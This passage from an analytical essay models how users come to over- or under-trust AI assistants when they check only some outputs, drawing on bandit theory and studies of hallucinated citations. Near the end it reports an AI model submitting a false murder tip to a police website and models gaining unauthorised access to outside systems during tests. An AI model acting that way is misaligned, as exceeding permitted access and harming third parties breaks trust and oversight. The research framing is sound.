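She can't improve on this by spreading her checks thinly. If she checks one summary in ten, she spends a tenth of the effort she would spend checking them all, and learns a tenth as fast. Loertscher and McLennan (2012), in *Some People Never Learn, Rationally*, describe the general pattern. When the uninformative action is at the edge of the agent's range of options, as checking nothing is, moving away from it typically brings losses and information in proportion. An agent who discounts the future heavily may therefore find that even a small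 amount of experimenting isn't worthwhile.

The two-point prior simplifies the example but isn't essential. The user in *PA-User* has beliefs spread over all possible rates, with a separate estimate for each subject area and for human and AI sources. If the analyst started with every error rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, her estimate would fall below 5% after 19 clean checks in a row. An assistant that is wrong 10% of the time has a 14% chance of passing all 19. One that is wrong 6% of the time has a 31% chance, but relying on it unchecked then takes her only one minute more per summary than checking would. At a 20% error rate, she would lose 15 minutes per summary, but the chance of passing is only 1.4%. As with the gambler's machines, very poor options are less likely to survive the trial than slightly poor ones.

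### Rare errors

The amount of checking depends much more on how rare the errors are. Suppose that a good assistant is wrong in 0.01% of outputs and a bad one in 0.1%, and that a missed error loses the user 10,000 minutes. As before, an unchecked output from the bad assistant loses the user ten minutes on average, and a check takes five. But a clean check now lowers the odds that the assistant is bad by less than 0.1%. The user needs about 3,300 clean checks in a row to bring the probability that the assistant is bad from 50% down to 5%. Those checks take nearly seven working weeks, compared with about two and a half hours for the original 31.

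Patience also helps much less when errors are rare. A myopic user stops after 248 clean checks, with a risk of 80% if the assistant is bad. A user with a discount factor of 0.99 stops after about 340, because she doesn't expect to find an error soon enough to benefit from it, and her risk is still 73%. When errors were common, the same patience cut the risk from 75% to 9%. So the trap is most serious for an AI whose errors are rare and very harmful, and a long record of clean checks doesn't rule it out.

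Rare errors cause a similar problem within a single long output. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) models a reader who checks a few randomly chosen claims in an AI-generated document and trusts it more if they are all correct. Suppose the document is equally likely to be error-free or to contain two false claims, and she checks five. If there are 20 claims, a faulty document passes her check 55% of the time, and a pass raises her probability that the document is error-free from 50% to 64%. If there are 200 claims and still only two false ones, a faulty document passes 95% of the time, so a pass raises that probability only to 51%.

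### Rules that never quite stop checking

A user who sees the truth only when she checks can still avoid the trap. Theorists classify such problems by how fast the unavoidable losses grow, and Grant and Leslie note that apple tasting is in the class called "easy". With the best algorithms, the total loss relative to someone who knows the true pattern from the start grows roughly as the square root of the number of items. With 100 times as many items, the total is only about ten times as large, so the average loss per item shrinks towards zero.

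Grant and Leslie obtain nearly this rate with Thompson sampling, a method from 1933. The learner draws one hypothesis at random according to her current beliefs and acts as if it were true. The analyst therefore checks each summary with the probability she currently gives to the assistant being bad. After three clean checks, she would still check the next summary with probability 43%. If the assistant is good, she checks less and less often, but the probability of a check never reaches zero.

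*Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (2021) suggests how rare checks can become. An attacker can falsify the payoffs that a learner observes, and the learner can verify some of them. Any algorithm that restores the usual logarithmic growth in losses needs a number of verifications that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds. At that minimum rate, going from a thousand rounds to a million would only double the number of verifications, but no fixed number is enough if the rounds continue indefinitely.

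Two recent papers continue this line of work. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) studies a learner who can choose the order in which she examines the items. *Gaussian Process Bandits for AI System Optimization with Selectively Verified Feedback* (Wu, 2026) considers developers who compare prompts or other configurations of an AI system. They see an easily obtained diagnostic signal after every run but can get only a limited number of trusted assessments. Wu proves that if the limit is too low, the worst-case loss grows in proportion to the number of runs, however the developer chooses which runs to assess.

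Wu's method for choosing what to check works well in simulations where the developer knows the possible patterns of reliability. But in a test on archived verdicts by language models acting as judges, it had to estimate those patterns from 144 trusted labels, and it lost between 11 and 17 times as much as a simpler method that spread its checks evenly.

### Is a rational trap a mistake?

All these rules are designed to keep the total loss low over a long run, but a user who discounts the future may reasonably have other aims. One could therefore object to calling the outcome a trap. The analyst with a discount factor of 0.99 stops after 25 clean checks because more checking isn't worth the effort to her. She would have chosen the same plan even if she had seen the whole calculation in advance, including the 9% risk of missing a bad assistant. If she does miss one, she has lost a fair bet,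 like a driver who skips optional insurance and then has an accident.

The theory supports this objection. In *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, Easley and Kiefer (1988) give a class of examples in which incomplete learning is optimal. Loertscher and McLennan prove that an agent who gives the future a little weight can follow an optimal plan into what they call a "learning trap".

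The objection doesn't excuse the myopic analyst if she expects to use the assistant for years and cares about those years, because three checks are then too few by her own standards. The objection is correct about the patient analyst, who isn't careless. But it covers only how well the plan serves her own interests, as she weighs them on the day she stops checking.

Her later interests may differ. At a discount factor of 0.99 per summary, a loss 500 summaries from now has less than 1% of the weight of a loss today. If she reads ten summaries each working day, that is ten weeks away. She will then mind the lost minutes as much as she minds today's, and she will wish she had checked more at the start. Yet she won't start checking then, or at any later point, because her beliefs will be the same and she will discount the following weeks just as steeply.

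Other people may also bear part of the loss. A wrong figure in a summary can mislead the firm's clients, who had no say in how long the analyst checked. Huang and colleagues' model centres on this conflict. In their illustrative figures, the difference between success and failure is worth 26 points to the institution and 14 to the worker, and the institution counts only 30% of the worker's effort. If doing the task by hand takes 2.5 points of effort and a check finds every error, the institution would want the worker to start checking at about one eighth of the error rate at which she finds it worthwhile.

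Huang and colleagues also apply their model to one clinician's records from a radiology dataset. Working alone, the clinician agreed with the experts on all 14 possible findings in 44.7% of cases. With the AI's help, this fell to 39.5%, while the average time per case fell by about a third. A clinician who values the time saved might prefer to work this way, although patients would not. However, the drop is only two cases out of 38, and Huang and colleagues present this as an illustration rather than a test.

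The workers in that model know how often the AI succeeds, so more information about it would not make them check more. In practice, a small personal stake and a lack of evidence can reinforce each other. Suppose that a missed error wastes 100 minutes, but the analyst loses only 60 of them and her colleagues lose the rest. Her threshold for checking rises to 8.3%, above her initial estimate of 5.5%, so if she is myopic she never makes a first check. If she knew that the assistant was bad, she would check every summary even if she counted only her own time, because its error rate of 10% is above that threshold.

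## Unwarranted trust and unwarranted distrust are different traps

The analyst who stops checking too early overestimates her assistant, while Rothschild's shop underestimates how profitable the price it gave up would be. Which mistake can last depends on whether using an option reveals how good it is.

### The hot stove effect

In most bandit problems, using an option reveals how good it is. A diner who overrates a restaurant goes back, eats a few disappointing meals and changes her mind, but one who underrates it stays away, so her low opinion lasts. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) calls this persistence the hot stove effect. The name refers to a cat that, after jumping on a hot stove, would never jump even on a cold one (Fujikawa, *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*).

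Denrell and March argue that anyone who repeats what has worked will become biased against options that look worse at first than they are. The bias is mainly against risky options, whose early results may be bad by chance, and novel ones. People may therefore seem risk-averse or resistant to change when they have only learned from experience. Slow, imprecise or forgetful learners are less biased because they are more likely to try an option again after a bad start, but they also stay longer with poor options.

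The effect can occur even when people only sample an option less after bad results. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a learner who samples an option twice, then takes ten more samples if the average is positive but only one more if it is negative. If the option's true average is zero, a learner whose first two payoffs average +1 can expect an overall average of 2/12, or about 0.17, after ten more samples, while one whose first two average −1 can expect −2/3 after one more. Good and bad starts are equally common, but because later samples dilute the bad ones less, 58.7% of learners end up with a negative average when the payoffs have a standard deviation of 1. This bias fades as samples accumulate, so a person who keeps trying an option occasionally will eventually judge it correctly.

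Bayesian learners' beliefs are right on average, but Denrell proves for normally distributed payoffs that most of these learners still underestimate an option if they sample it more when they think well of it. If they sample it less when they think well of it, most overestimate it.

Checking an AI follows this reversed pattern, because users check less when they think well of the AI. In the example with three clean checks, seven in eight users end up believing the error rate is just under 5%, slightly lower than their initial estimate of 5.5%. The other one in eight keep checking and learn that their assistant is wrong 10% of the time.

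### When using the AI reveals its errors

Some errors are obvious as soon as someone uses the output. Suppose a programmer can ask an assistant for short scripts or write them herself, and a faulty script crashes at once. Delegating is worthwhile if at least 65% of the assistant's scripts work. She thinks the assistant is equally likely to be good, with 90% of scripts working, or bad, with 50%. She therefore expects 70% of the scripts to work, so she tries it.

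If the first script crashes, her estimate falls to 57%, and if she is myopic, she goes back to writing scripts by hand. She also gives up if the first script works and the second crashes. With a good assistant, these two starts have a combined probability of 19%, and later runs of failures raise the total chance that she gives up to about 26%. She then sees no more of its scripts, so she never finds out that she was wrong. With a bad assistant, she is certain to give up eventually, because it keeps producing failures for as long as she uses it.

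Rothschild's result therefore implies that users can permanently stop using a good AI when using it would reveal its errors. They can permanently overtrust an AI only when using it hides the errors, as it does for the analyst.

A user who starts by checking every output can fall into either trap. A run of clean checks may persuade her to rely on the AI without checking, and a run of errors may persuade her to do the work herself. If unchecked errors stay hidden, she learns nothing more about the AI in either case. To escape, the distrustful user needs to try the AI again, whereas the trusting user needs to check its outputs. An employer would also find the distrustful user more easily, because usage statistics show disuse but don't distinguish unchecked reliance on a bad assistant from reliance on a good one.

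### Do people abandon an AI after seeing it err?

Lasting disuse occurs only if users react to errors strongly enough to quit. Psychologists have studied such reactions as algorithm aversion. In the older experiments, people stopped using fairly simple algorithms after seeing even minor mistakes, and they penalised an algorithm more harshly than a human adviser. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) mentions one possible reason, that users want perfect predictions and have little tolerance for mistakes. Other researchers have found the opposite, a preference for algorithms over human judgment called algorithm appreciation.

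The reaction was milder in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), which tested a generative AI tool that draws diagrams from written prompts. The 577 participants, all US adults, watched ten attempts, of which one, three or five failed. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new tasks, where each success earned 50 cents. The rules made it best to bid what the chance was worth to them. The mean bids were 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five.

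A participant who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate she had seen would have valued a try at 45, 35 and 25 cents. The actual bids were lower throughout but fell much less. Participants wrote their own prompts for the new tasks, so they may have expected to do worse than the demonstrations. Expecting 60% of the demonstrated success rate would explain the 27-cent bid, but would imply a bid of only 15 cents after five failures. So these participants were cautious about the tool in general and reacted weakly to its errors. Whether the failures were on easy or hard diagrams also made no significant difference.

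The experiment measures how people react to errors, but it can't show whether disuse lasts. All participants watched ten attempts whatever they thought of the tool, and they didn't see the results of their own prompts until the end.

*Learning to Trust* (2026) suggests that people can also regain trust when they see an AI succeed. It estimates learning rates, which measure how strongly an outcome changes a participant's trust. When the AI was overconfident, the rate was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.29 after a correct one. When it was underconfident, the rate was 0.14 after a wrong answer and 0.51 after a correct one. Participants seem to have learned most from the most informative outcomes, which is evidence against a general refusal to forgive machines. If that holds outside the experiment, distrust will last mainly among people who no longer see what the AI can do.

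The evidence that avoidance preserves distrust comes mostly from settings without AI. Denrell reports good experimental support for the hot stove effect in individuals, and notes that researchers have used it to explain why people underestimate how trustworthy others are. Someone who refuses to trust a stranger doesn't find out whether the stranger would have behaved well.

### Improvements that users never discover

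Distrust can also be confined to certain tasks. In Gans's model, a user learns which tasks the AI does reliably. Each task has its own error level, and delegating it is worthwhile only if that level is below a limit set by the stakes. The user doesn't know these levels, but she believes similar tasks have similar levels. When she delegates a task and evaluates the result, she gets a noisy measurement of its error level and updates her estimates for that task and similar ones.

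Because a bad failure can be expensive, she delegates a task only if

estimated error + safety factor × uncertainty ≤ limit.

Suppose her limit is 10 and her safety factor is 2. If she estimates the error on some task at 6, with an uncertainty of 3, the sum is 6 + 2 × 3 = 12. She avoids the task although her best estimate is well within the limit, and gets no further reading that could reduce her uncertainty.

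Now the developer releases a better version. Gans assumes that it is at least as good as the old one on every task, and that the user keeps her old beliefs until she sees new evidence. He also assumes that she learns nothing from one task about tasks beyond a certain distance from it, and that after the release she gets feedback only on tasks she delegates.

Two possible updates could be identical on every task within that distance of the ones the user has evaluated, while one is much better on all other tasks. She gets the same feedback from both, so she forms the same beliefs and delegates the same tasks. The additional improvement has no value to her unless she tries something outside her familiar area. Gans calls this the "abstention trap".

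Gans assumes that updates never make the AI worse, so users who avoid tasks do so out of ignorance rather than prudence. If a new version could be worse on some tasks, a well-informed user might also have reason to avoid them. The limit on similarity means that one good result can't reveal the AI's quality on every task. Gans notes that if similarity instead fades gradually with distance, the result still holds approximately for tasks that are far enough away.

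Users can more easily discover improvements on tasks close to those they already delegate. If the AI does unexpectedly well on a delegated task, the user also lowers her estimates for neighbouring tasks, and some of those tasks may then come within her limit. A lawyer who delegates summaries of short contracts may gradually find out that the AI now handles long ones, but she might never find out that it can also check a tax calculation.

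In this model, unwarranted trust doesn't last the way unwarranted distrust can. A user who wrongly believes that a task is safe delegates it, gets poor readings and stops delegating it. But she gets readings only from comparing results with the truth or from audited tests. If she delegates without either check, her map can stay too favourable.

Gans also describes how an organisation may start with too much trust and end with too little. It adopts an AI because of a benchmark that gives too little weight to the tasks where the AI is weak. In the basic version of Gans's model, workers experience twice the average error that the benchmark suggests. They run into failures, lose trust and use the AI only for a few safe tasks, so they may miss later improvements on the tasks they avoid.

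### A supervisor who learns only when she acts

In other settings, a person's feedback depends on what she does about a case. De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, give the example of a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy. For each patient, she forms her own judgment and sees a machine's recommendation, without knowing whether the machine is better or worse than she is. If she orders the biopsy, the result shows whether the machine was right. If she doesn't, she never finds out, and she leaves her belief about the machine unchanged. De Véricourt and Gurkan call this pattern "verification bias". Like the myopic analyst, the doctor makes the best choice for the case at hand and doesn't experiment.

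Suppose the doctor is right about 80% of the patients who need a biopsy and 80% of those who don't. A better machine is right about 90% of each group, and a worse one about 70%. She orders a biopsy if her judgment and the machine's together raise the probability that the patient needs one above the base rate, the share of all patients who need one. With these numbers, she follows the machine whenever she thinks it is more likely to be better than worse, and otherwise follows her own judgment.

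If the machine recommends a biopsy and the patient needed it, the odds that the machine is better rise by a factor of 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29. If the patient didn't need it, the odds fall to a third of their previous value (0.1/0.3), so one false alarm cancels more than four justified ones.

While the doctor follows her own judgment, she orders biopsies for some patients the machine would have cleared. From the results, she learns how accurate both its alarms and its all-clears are, and her belief tends towards the truth. While she follows the machine, she orders biopsies only for patients it flags, so she never learns whether its all-clears are correct. Which way her belief then moves depends on the base rate as well as on the machine's quality.

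If 10% of patients need a biopsy and the machine is better than the doctor, it raises nine justified and nine false alarms per 100 patients. While the doctor follows the machine, her confidence in it tends to fall. Once she thinks it is probably worse than she is, she returns to her own judgment, and her confidence in the machine recovers until she follows it again. She switches back and forth like this forever, regularly overruling a machine that is better than she is.

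De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this happens whenever the base rate p is at or below a certain level. At that level, justified and false alarms from a better machine balance exactly:

p × 0.9 × log(0.9/0.7) + (1 − p) × 0.1 × log(0.1/0.3) = 0.

The solution in this example is about 33%. Above that level, she eventually learns that the better machine is better.

The opposite failure can occur when most patients need a biopsy. If 70% do, a worse machine raises 49 justified and nine false alarms per 100 patients. The nine false alarms cancel about 39 of the justified ones, so the doctor's confidence in the machine tends to rise while she follows it. She may end up certain that it is better than she is. But if her confidence drops low enough early on, she relies on her own judgment and discovers the truth. She can reach the wrong conclusion only if the base rate is above about 65%, where a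 worse machine's justified and false alarms cancel out (calculated by replacing the frequencies 0.9 and 0.1 outside the logarithms with 0.7 and 0.3). Between 33% and 65%, she learns the truth about either machine.

These failures differ from Rothschild's because the doctor overlooks evidence she has. At a base rate of 10%, the better machine recommends a biopsy for 18% of patients and the worse one for 34%. She could learn a good deal just by counting these recommendations, without knowing which were justified. De Véricourt and Gurkan show that both failures disappear if she also applies Bayes' rule to the unverified cases, comparing the machine's recommendations with her own judgments. Both failures also disappear if she sees the outcome of every case. In the 10% example, she needs to give the unverified cases only about 43% of their proper weight to stop hesitating.

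The model is therefore evidence about supervisors who ignore unverified cases, and it doesn't satisfy the argument's third premise, that the user reads her evidence correctly. Still, the full calculation is hard, because the doctor would have to know the base rate and how accurate each kind of machine is.

De Véricourt and Gurkan also consider a supervisor who gives the machine's mistakes too much weight, which is one way to represent algorithm aversion. With a base rate of 10%, a doctor who gives mistakes a little more than twice their proper weight no longer hesitates about the better machine, because she is certain to conclude that it is worse. With a base rate of 70%, a doctor who gives mistakes about 25% too much weight avoids wrongly trusting the worse machine and still recognises the better one.

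ESMT Berlin, the researchers' business school, points out in *Machines can make better decisions than humans* (2023) that a supervisor who often overrules a good machine need not be averse to it. The doctor in the example with a base rate of 10% doesn't dislike machines or give their mistakes extra weight. A hospital that counted how often she overruled the machine could not tell her apart from a colleague who simply distrusted it.

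### What people observe, and which error lasts

In *The Confidence Game* (2026), an AI reports how confident it is, and the user then delegates the task or does it herself. She sees the result of the AI's work only if she delegates, so a user who distrusts the AI too much to delegate can judge it only by its reports. In Biswas's model, the optimistic signal from unchecked use tends to raise a user's trust, whereas the analyst's belief stays the same.

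The table compares what people observe in each case. It assumes that they don't experiment in order to learn.

| Who is learning | What reveals the truth | What reveals little or nothing | Error that can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rothschild's shop | Charging a price | Leaving that price unused | Too low an opinion of the better price |
| Programmer whose scripts crash visibly | Using the AI | Writing scripts by hand | Distrust of a good AI |
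| User in *The Confidence Game* | Delegating the task | Doing it herself, with only the AI's reported confidence to go by | Distrust of a good AI |
| User in the model by Gans | Delegating a task and evaluating the result | Avoiding that kind of task | Distrust on tasks where the AI has improved |
| Doctor in the model by de Véricourt and Gurkan | Ordering a biopsy | Not ordering one | Endless hesitation about a better machine if few patients need a biopsy; trust in a worse one if most do |
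| User in the model by Biswas | Checking an answer | Accepting it unchecked, which gives too favourable an impression | Too much trust |
| Analyst with her summaries | Checking a summary | Using it unchecked | Trust in a bad AI |

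## Whether unchecked errors come to light by themselves

The analyst gets stuck because a wrong summary looks like a right one when she doesn't check it. In practice, a colleague may notice an impossible debt figure, or a client may complain. The surfacing rate is the share of unchecked errors that the user learns of in such ways. Under Premise 2, that unchecked use brings no evidence of errors, this rate is zero.

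An error surfaces only if it has a visible consequence, the user learns of that consequence, and she traces it to the AI. If each of these steps succeeds half the time, one error in eight surfaces.

### From a trap to a delay

The analyst's new assistant is again wrong in 1% of summaries if it is good and in 10% if it is bad. A check takes her five minutes, and a missed error loses her 100. Suppose that 10% of unchecked errors surface soon after she has used the summary, too late to prevent the loss, and that she knows this rate. On average, one error then surfaces per 100 unchecked summaries if the assistant is bad, and one per 1,000 if it is good.

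When she stopped after three clean checks, her odds that the assistant was bad were 0.75, and she would check again if they rose above 0.8. A surfaced error multiplies the odds by 10. Each unchecked summary with no surfaced error lowers them by about 0.9%, because that outcome has probability 0.99 with a bad assistant and 0.999 with a good one. The first surfaced error therefore makes her resume checking, unless about 250 or more summaries without one came before it.

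Until then, relying on a bad assistant takes her five minutes more per summary than checking would. The first error surfaces after 100 summaries on average, so she loses about 500 minutes. In 8% of cases that error comes too late to change her mind by itself and she has to wait for another, which raises the average to about 560 minutes, or 112 summaries. Each time she resumes checking, there is also about a one in four chance that a new run of clean checks will lead her to stop again, which brings the average total to roughly 750 minutes. But she can't stay wrong forever, because she keeps getting evidence even when she doesn't check.

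Even when the assistant is good, errors that come to light can cause a false alarm. The chance that they ever lead the user to resume checking is about one in four, and she then spends roughly an hour on needless checks before she stops again.

The size of the delay follows from a short formula. If the AI's error rate is e and the surfacing rate is s, the first error surfaces after 1/(e × s) outputs on average. Each of those outputs loses the user e × L − c more than a check would, where L is the loss from a missed error and c the cost of a check. The expected loss before the first error surfaces is therefore

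(e × L − c) / (e × s) = (L − c/e) / s.

With a surfacing rate of 1% instead of 10%, the analyst would lose 5,000 minutes. The delay is also much longer for the rare errors considered earlier, which occur in 0.1% of a bad assistant's outputs and lose the user 10,000 minutes each. At a surfacing rate of 10%, the user would wait an average of 10,000 outputs for one of these errors to surface and would lose more than 800 hours. Many users would change jobs or assistants before then, so for them the delay is hardly better than a permanent trap.

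Tong proves a general version of this escape for the human overseer of an AI. The overseer is in the failure region if the AI's proposal is harmful but she thinks harm too unlikely to step in. Suppose the AI keeps carrying out the same proposal and she sees an outcome each time. Let η be the average amount by which one outcome raises the logarithm of her odds of harm. If η is above zero, she leaves the failure region after a finite expected number of outcomes, which lies between

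G / η and (G + M) / η.

Here G is the gap between her current log odds and the level at which she would step in, and M is the largest rise that a single outcome can cause. For the analyst, G is 0.063, M is 2.303 and η is 0.0141, so her average of 112 summaries lies between the bounds of about 4 and 168. Premise 2 amounts to assuming that η is zero, in which case she never steps in.

Tong's theorem requires that some outcomes be more likely under a harmful proposal than a safe one, or less likely, and that the overseer apply Bayes' rule to them. These differences can be very small if bad outcomes also have other causes. Suppose 5% of the analyst's reports run into trouble for reasons unrelated to the assistant, and she can't tell these cases from the assistant's errors. A report in trouble then raises her odds by only 17% instead of tenfold, and η falls to about a twentieth of its former value.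 She may start and stop checking many times before she knows which assistant she has.

### Advice with and without the right answers

The four preregistered experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* show what people learn about an adviser when nobody tells them the right answers. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about science, logic and probability, and got about half right. They then discussed five of the questions, one at a time, with an adviser that argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. In most conditions the adviser was a language model.

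On the first four questions, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The table gives the share of participants who then switched to its answer, counting only those who talked with a language model.

| Experiment | Participants | Told the right answers? | Adviser had always been right | Right half of the time | Always wrong |
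|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 students | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 128 students | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | 106 students | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | 97 students | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | 140 adults recruited online | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

The third experiment is the strongest test, because the researchers randomly assigned which participants would learn the right answers. The last question was also one that the participant had already answered correctly and with great confidence, so switching was a mistake. Participants who had learned the right answers switched much less often if the adviser had misled them before. The others switched somewhat more often after four wrong answers in a row from the adviser (48%, against 38% otherwise), but this difference was not significant and could be due to chance.

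Another 217 students in the third experiment saw only a one-line hint instead of a conversation, and they switched far less often (17% against 42% overall). In the fourth experiment, some participants had a human adviser. Over all five questions, including those on which they had agreed from the start, participants' final answers matched a language model's 83% of the time and a human's 65%. On the first question, before the advisers had any record, 83% of the participants who disagreed with a model switched to its answer, compared with 50% of those who disagreed with a human. So participants began with high trust in the models and needed to learn of mistakes to lose it.

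Participants without feedback could detect the errors to some extent. On the first four questions of the third experiment, those who disagreed with the model switched to its answer 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong, so many of them evidently found the false arguments less convincing. Yet they did not conclude that the model was unreliable, and on the last question they trusted it as much as the other participants did. Premise 2 may therefore hold in effect even where unchecked use provides some evidence of errors, if users draw no conclusion from it.

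The study tests that premise and not the decision to stop checking, because the instructions forbade outside sources and the researchers excluded anyone who admitted to using one. The design also made disagreement with the adviser weak evidence against it, since participants were highly confident about the first four questions but had got exactly half of them wrong. Users often have better evidence. When an accountant disagrees with an AI about a tax rule, for example, the disagreement is usually a more reliable sign of an error. Participants also earned nothing for accuracy and had only five short conversations in one sitting, so months of ordinary use might teach people more. Everyone in the conditions without feedback was a student.

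### Who hears about an error, and when

Feedback in ordinary life lies between the two conditions of the experiments, and it varies a great deal with the task.

| Output | How an error can surface | When | Who notices first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that fails its tests | The test fails | Within minutes | The user |
| Code with a latent flaw | The program breaks under heavy use, or somebody attacks it | Months later or never | Customers or attackers |
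| Invented citation in a court filing | Somebody looks it up | Usually while the case is running | The opponent or the judge |
| Invented citation in a scientific paper | Somebody looks it up | Months later or never | A reviewer or a reader |
| Clinical advice | The patient gets worse, or a later test contradicts it | Days to years later | The patient or another doctor |
| Summary of a document | Somebody goes back to the document | Weeks later or never | Whoever opens the document |
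| Career or financial advice | The result disappoints | Often years later | The user, who may not know what caused it |

The two rows on code can apply to the same program. In Tong's example, a chief executive without technical training supervises a coding agent. The agent's change to the login system exposes a hidden timing fault, so logins sometimes fail when many people use the system at once. The executive sees only failure rates and complaints, which are evidence about the change, but she could easily blame them on heavy traffic.

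Courts do much more to bring errors to the user's attention, because anyone can confirm that a cited case doesn't exist and the other side has a reason to look. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York federal judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations.

The legal researcher Damien Charlotin maintains a database of such cases worldwide. It contained 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,334 by late November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). But the quarterly numbers fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and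 tools, and doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered.

These counts can't be used to calculate what share of invented citations comes to light, because nobody knows how many of them courts and opponents have missed. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database mainly covers cases in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, and that the full set of fake citations is necessarily larger.

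The calculation for the analyst also depended on the user checking again after an error surfaced. Some lawyers have not checked again even then. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a lawyer who, after his clerk caught fabricated quotes in a first draft, asked the AI to correct them and filed the new version without reviewing it. The judge found seven more quotes that were invented or misrepresented, and fined him $1,000. Masnick, in *ai hallucinations*, reports on lawyers for an American campaign group who replaced a brief containing fake cases with one that contained more of them.

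In an early case against the airline Avianca, the lawyers defended their citations when the other side and the court challenged them. They submitted copies of the decisions, which, as Charlotin notes, also came from ChatGPT. Asking the same AI again doesn't count as a check here, because it isn't an independent source. These cases show that lawyers sometimes keep using AI outputs unchecked after an error surfaces, but they can't show how often, since a lawyer who starts checking after a first warning has no second case to report.

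Researchers can estimate how many errors get through in scientific papers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, tried to match 111 million references in 2.5 million papers with existing works. Some references had failed to match even before language models were widely used, so the researchers counted only the excess over that earlier level. By this conservative method, they estimate that the four collections they examined gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

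Most of these references got through review. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the invented references submitted to arXiv, a large preprint server, got past its moderators. They also tracked 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references to journal publication and found 85.3% of the invented references still in the published versions.

The share that authors heard about is probably lower. The moderators don't systematically audit reference lists, and they may reject a paper for other faults without mentioning its references. Zhao and colleagues consider science arguably the best case for catching invented material, because it has good indexes, strong citation norms and several layers of review. If so, the 10% assumed for the analyst may be too high for ordinary office documents. Even prominent documents can be published with errors. According to *A major KPMG report on AI was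 found to be chock-full* (Hale, 2026), a published KPMG report on AI contained numerous AI hallucinations.

Advice is even harder to judge by its results. A patient may recover despite a wrong diagnosis, or get worse and go to another doctor. In either case, the first doctor doesn't learn of the mistake. Job applications and business decisions depend on so many things that it is hard to tell from a failure whether the advice was bad. On historical, political or personal matters, people may never learn the right answer.

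When an AI acts by itself, people may not know there is an output to check. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) recounts that the model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The police knew nothing of the tip until Anthropic told them 81 days later, on 7 October, a date given in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). They then found it in the site's records, where a filter had marked it as spam. It was never forwarded to them, which kept it from doing harm but also kept them from noticing it.

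A delay this long matters even if every error eventually surfaces. If the analyst reads ten summaries each working day and takes 81 days to learn of an error, she relies on nearly 600 more summaries in the meantime. With a bad assistant, she loses about 2,900 minutes on top of the earlier 500.

Anthropic took even longer to find another incident. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. One dated from January 2026, but Anthropic identified it only in August, when it scanned a set of transcripts that an earlier search had missed. A deliberate check found this error, so it doesn't count towards the surfacing rate, although the public report may now inform other users.

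### Outputs that look wrong

A user can sometimes learn from an output just by reading it, before anything goes wrong. For example, a summary may give a total that is smaller than one of its parts, or name a chief executive who left years ago. An unchecked output is informative if a bad AI is more likely than a good one to produce an output that looks like it.

Suppose that 30% of wrong summaries look odd to the analyst, and so do 2% of correct ones. A bad assistant produces an odd-looking summary 4.8% of the time and a good one 2.3%, so an odd look alone roughly doubles the odds that the assistant is bad. After her three clean checks, the analyst would put the chance that an odd-looking summary is wrong at 43%, far above her threshold of 5%, so she checks it even though she has stopped checking the others. If the assistant is bad, she finds her first error this way after 33 summaries on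 average, usually soon enough to make her resume checking everything.

Invented citations differ visibly from real ones. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) audited 69,557 citations produced by ten language models and trained a classifier to recognise the invented ones from the citation text alone. Given one invented and one real citation at random, the classifier rates the invented one as more suspicious about 88% of the time. The main clue is that invented citations list fewer authors. Agreement between models also helps to identify accurate citations, since 95.6% of those on which at least three models agreed were accurate, compared with 16.5% overall.

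Whether a person notices such marks depends on what she knows. Zhao and colleagues found that senior authors on arXiv papers with invented references had 62% fewer previous publications than senior authors on comparable papers without invented references. The researchers suggest that people who know a field less well find it harder to recognise a source that doesn't exist. Another possible explanation is that less experienced authors use AI more. People often turn to an AI for help with subjects they don't know well, where they are least likely to see that an answer looks wrong.

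### Whether the errors that surface are typical

A surfaced error is good evidence about hidden errors only if the two tend to occur together. Suppose that both the good and the bad assistant invent a figure in 1% of summaries, and that every invented figure surfaces. The bad assistant also takes figures from the wrong quarter in another 9% of summaries, and these errors never surface. One tenth of the bad assistant's errors come to light, as before. But invented figures are equally common with both assistants, so the analyst's odds stay at 0.75 when one surfaces, and she can find them for years without learning which assistant she has.

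Invented citations and other legal errors may differ in a similar way. A quick search reveals that a case doesn't exist, but somebody has to read a real case to discover that it doesn't support the argument. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which legal research tools that draw on real documents still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. The audit of scientific papers couldn't detect real sources that don't support the claims, because it tested only whether a cited title exists.

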